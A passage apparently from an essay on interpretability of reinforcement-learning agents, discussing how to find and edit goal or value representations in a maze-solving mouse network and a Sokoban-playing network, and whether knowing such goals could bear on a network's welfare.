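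No one devalued the cheese, either. A rat can lose its appetite for food pellets, but the mouse's network has no input that could signal that cheese has lost its value. An experimenter could train a mouse on two foods, with an extra input showing which one it has just eaten its fill of, and then look for a state that changes with a food's value but not with its location. Editing that state would come closer to changing what the mouse pursues than editing the network's representation of where the cheese is.

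Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that knowing a network's goals might one day help people judge whether it is happy, if its welfare matters at all. To judge this for the Sokoban-playing network, people would first need to decide what counts as satisfying a goal. An edit that hid every empty target from the network would leave it with nowhere to push a box, and it is hard to say whether that would satisfy the network's goal or just remove the goal.
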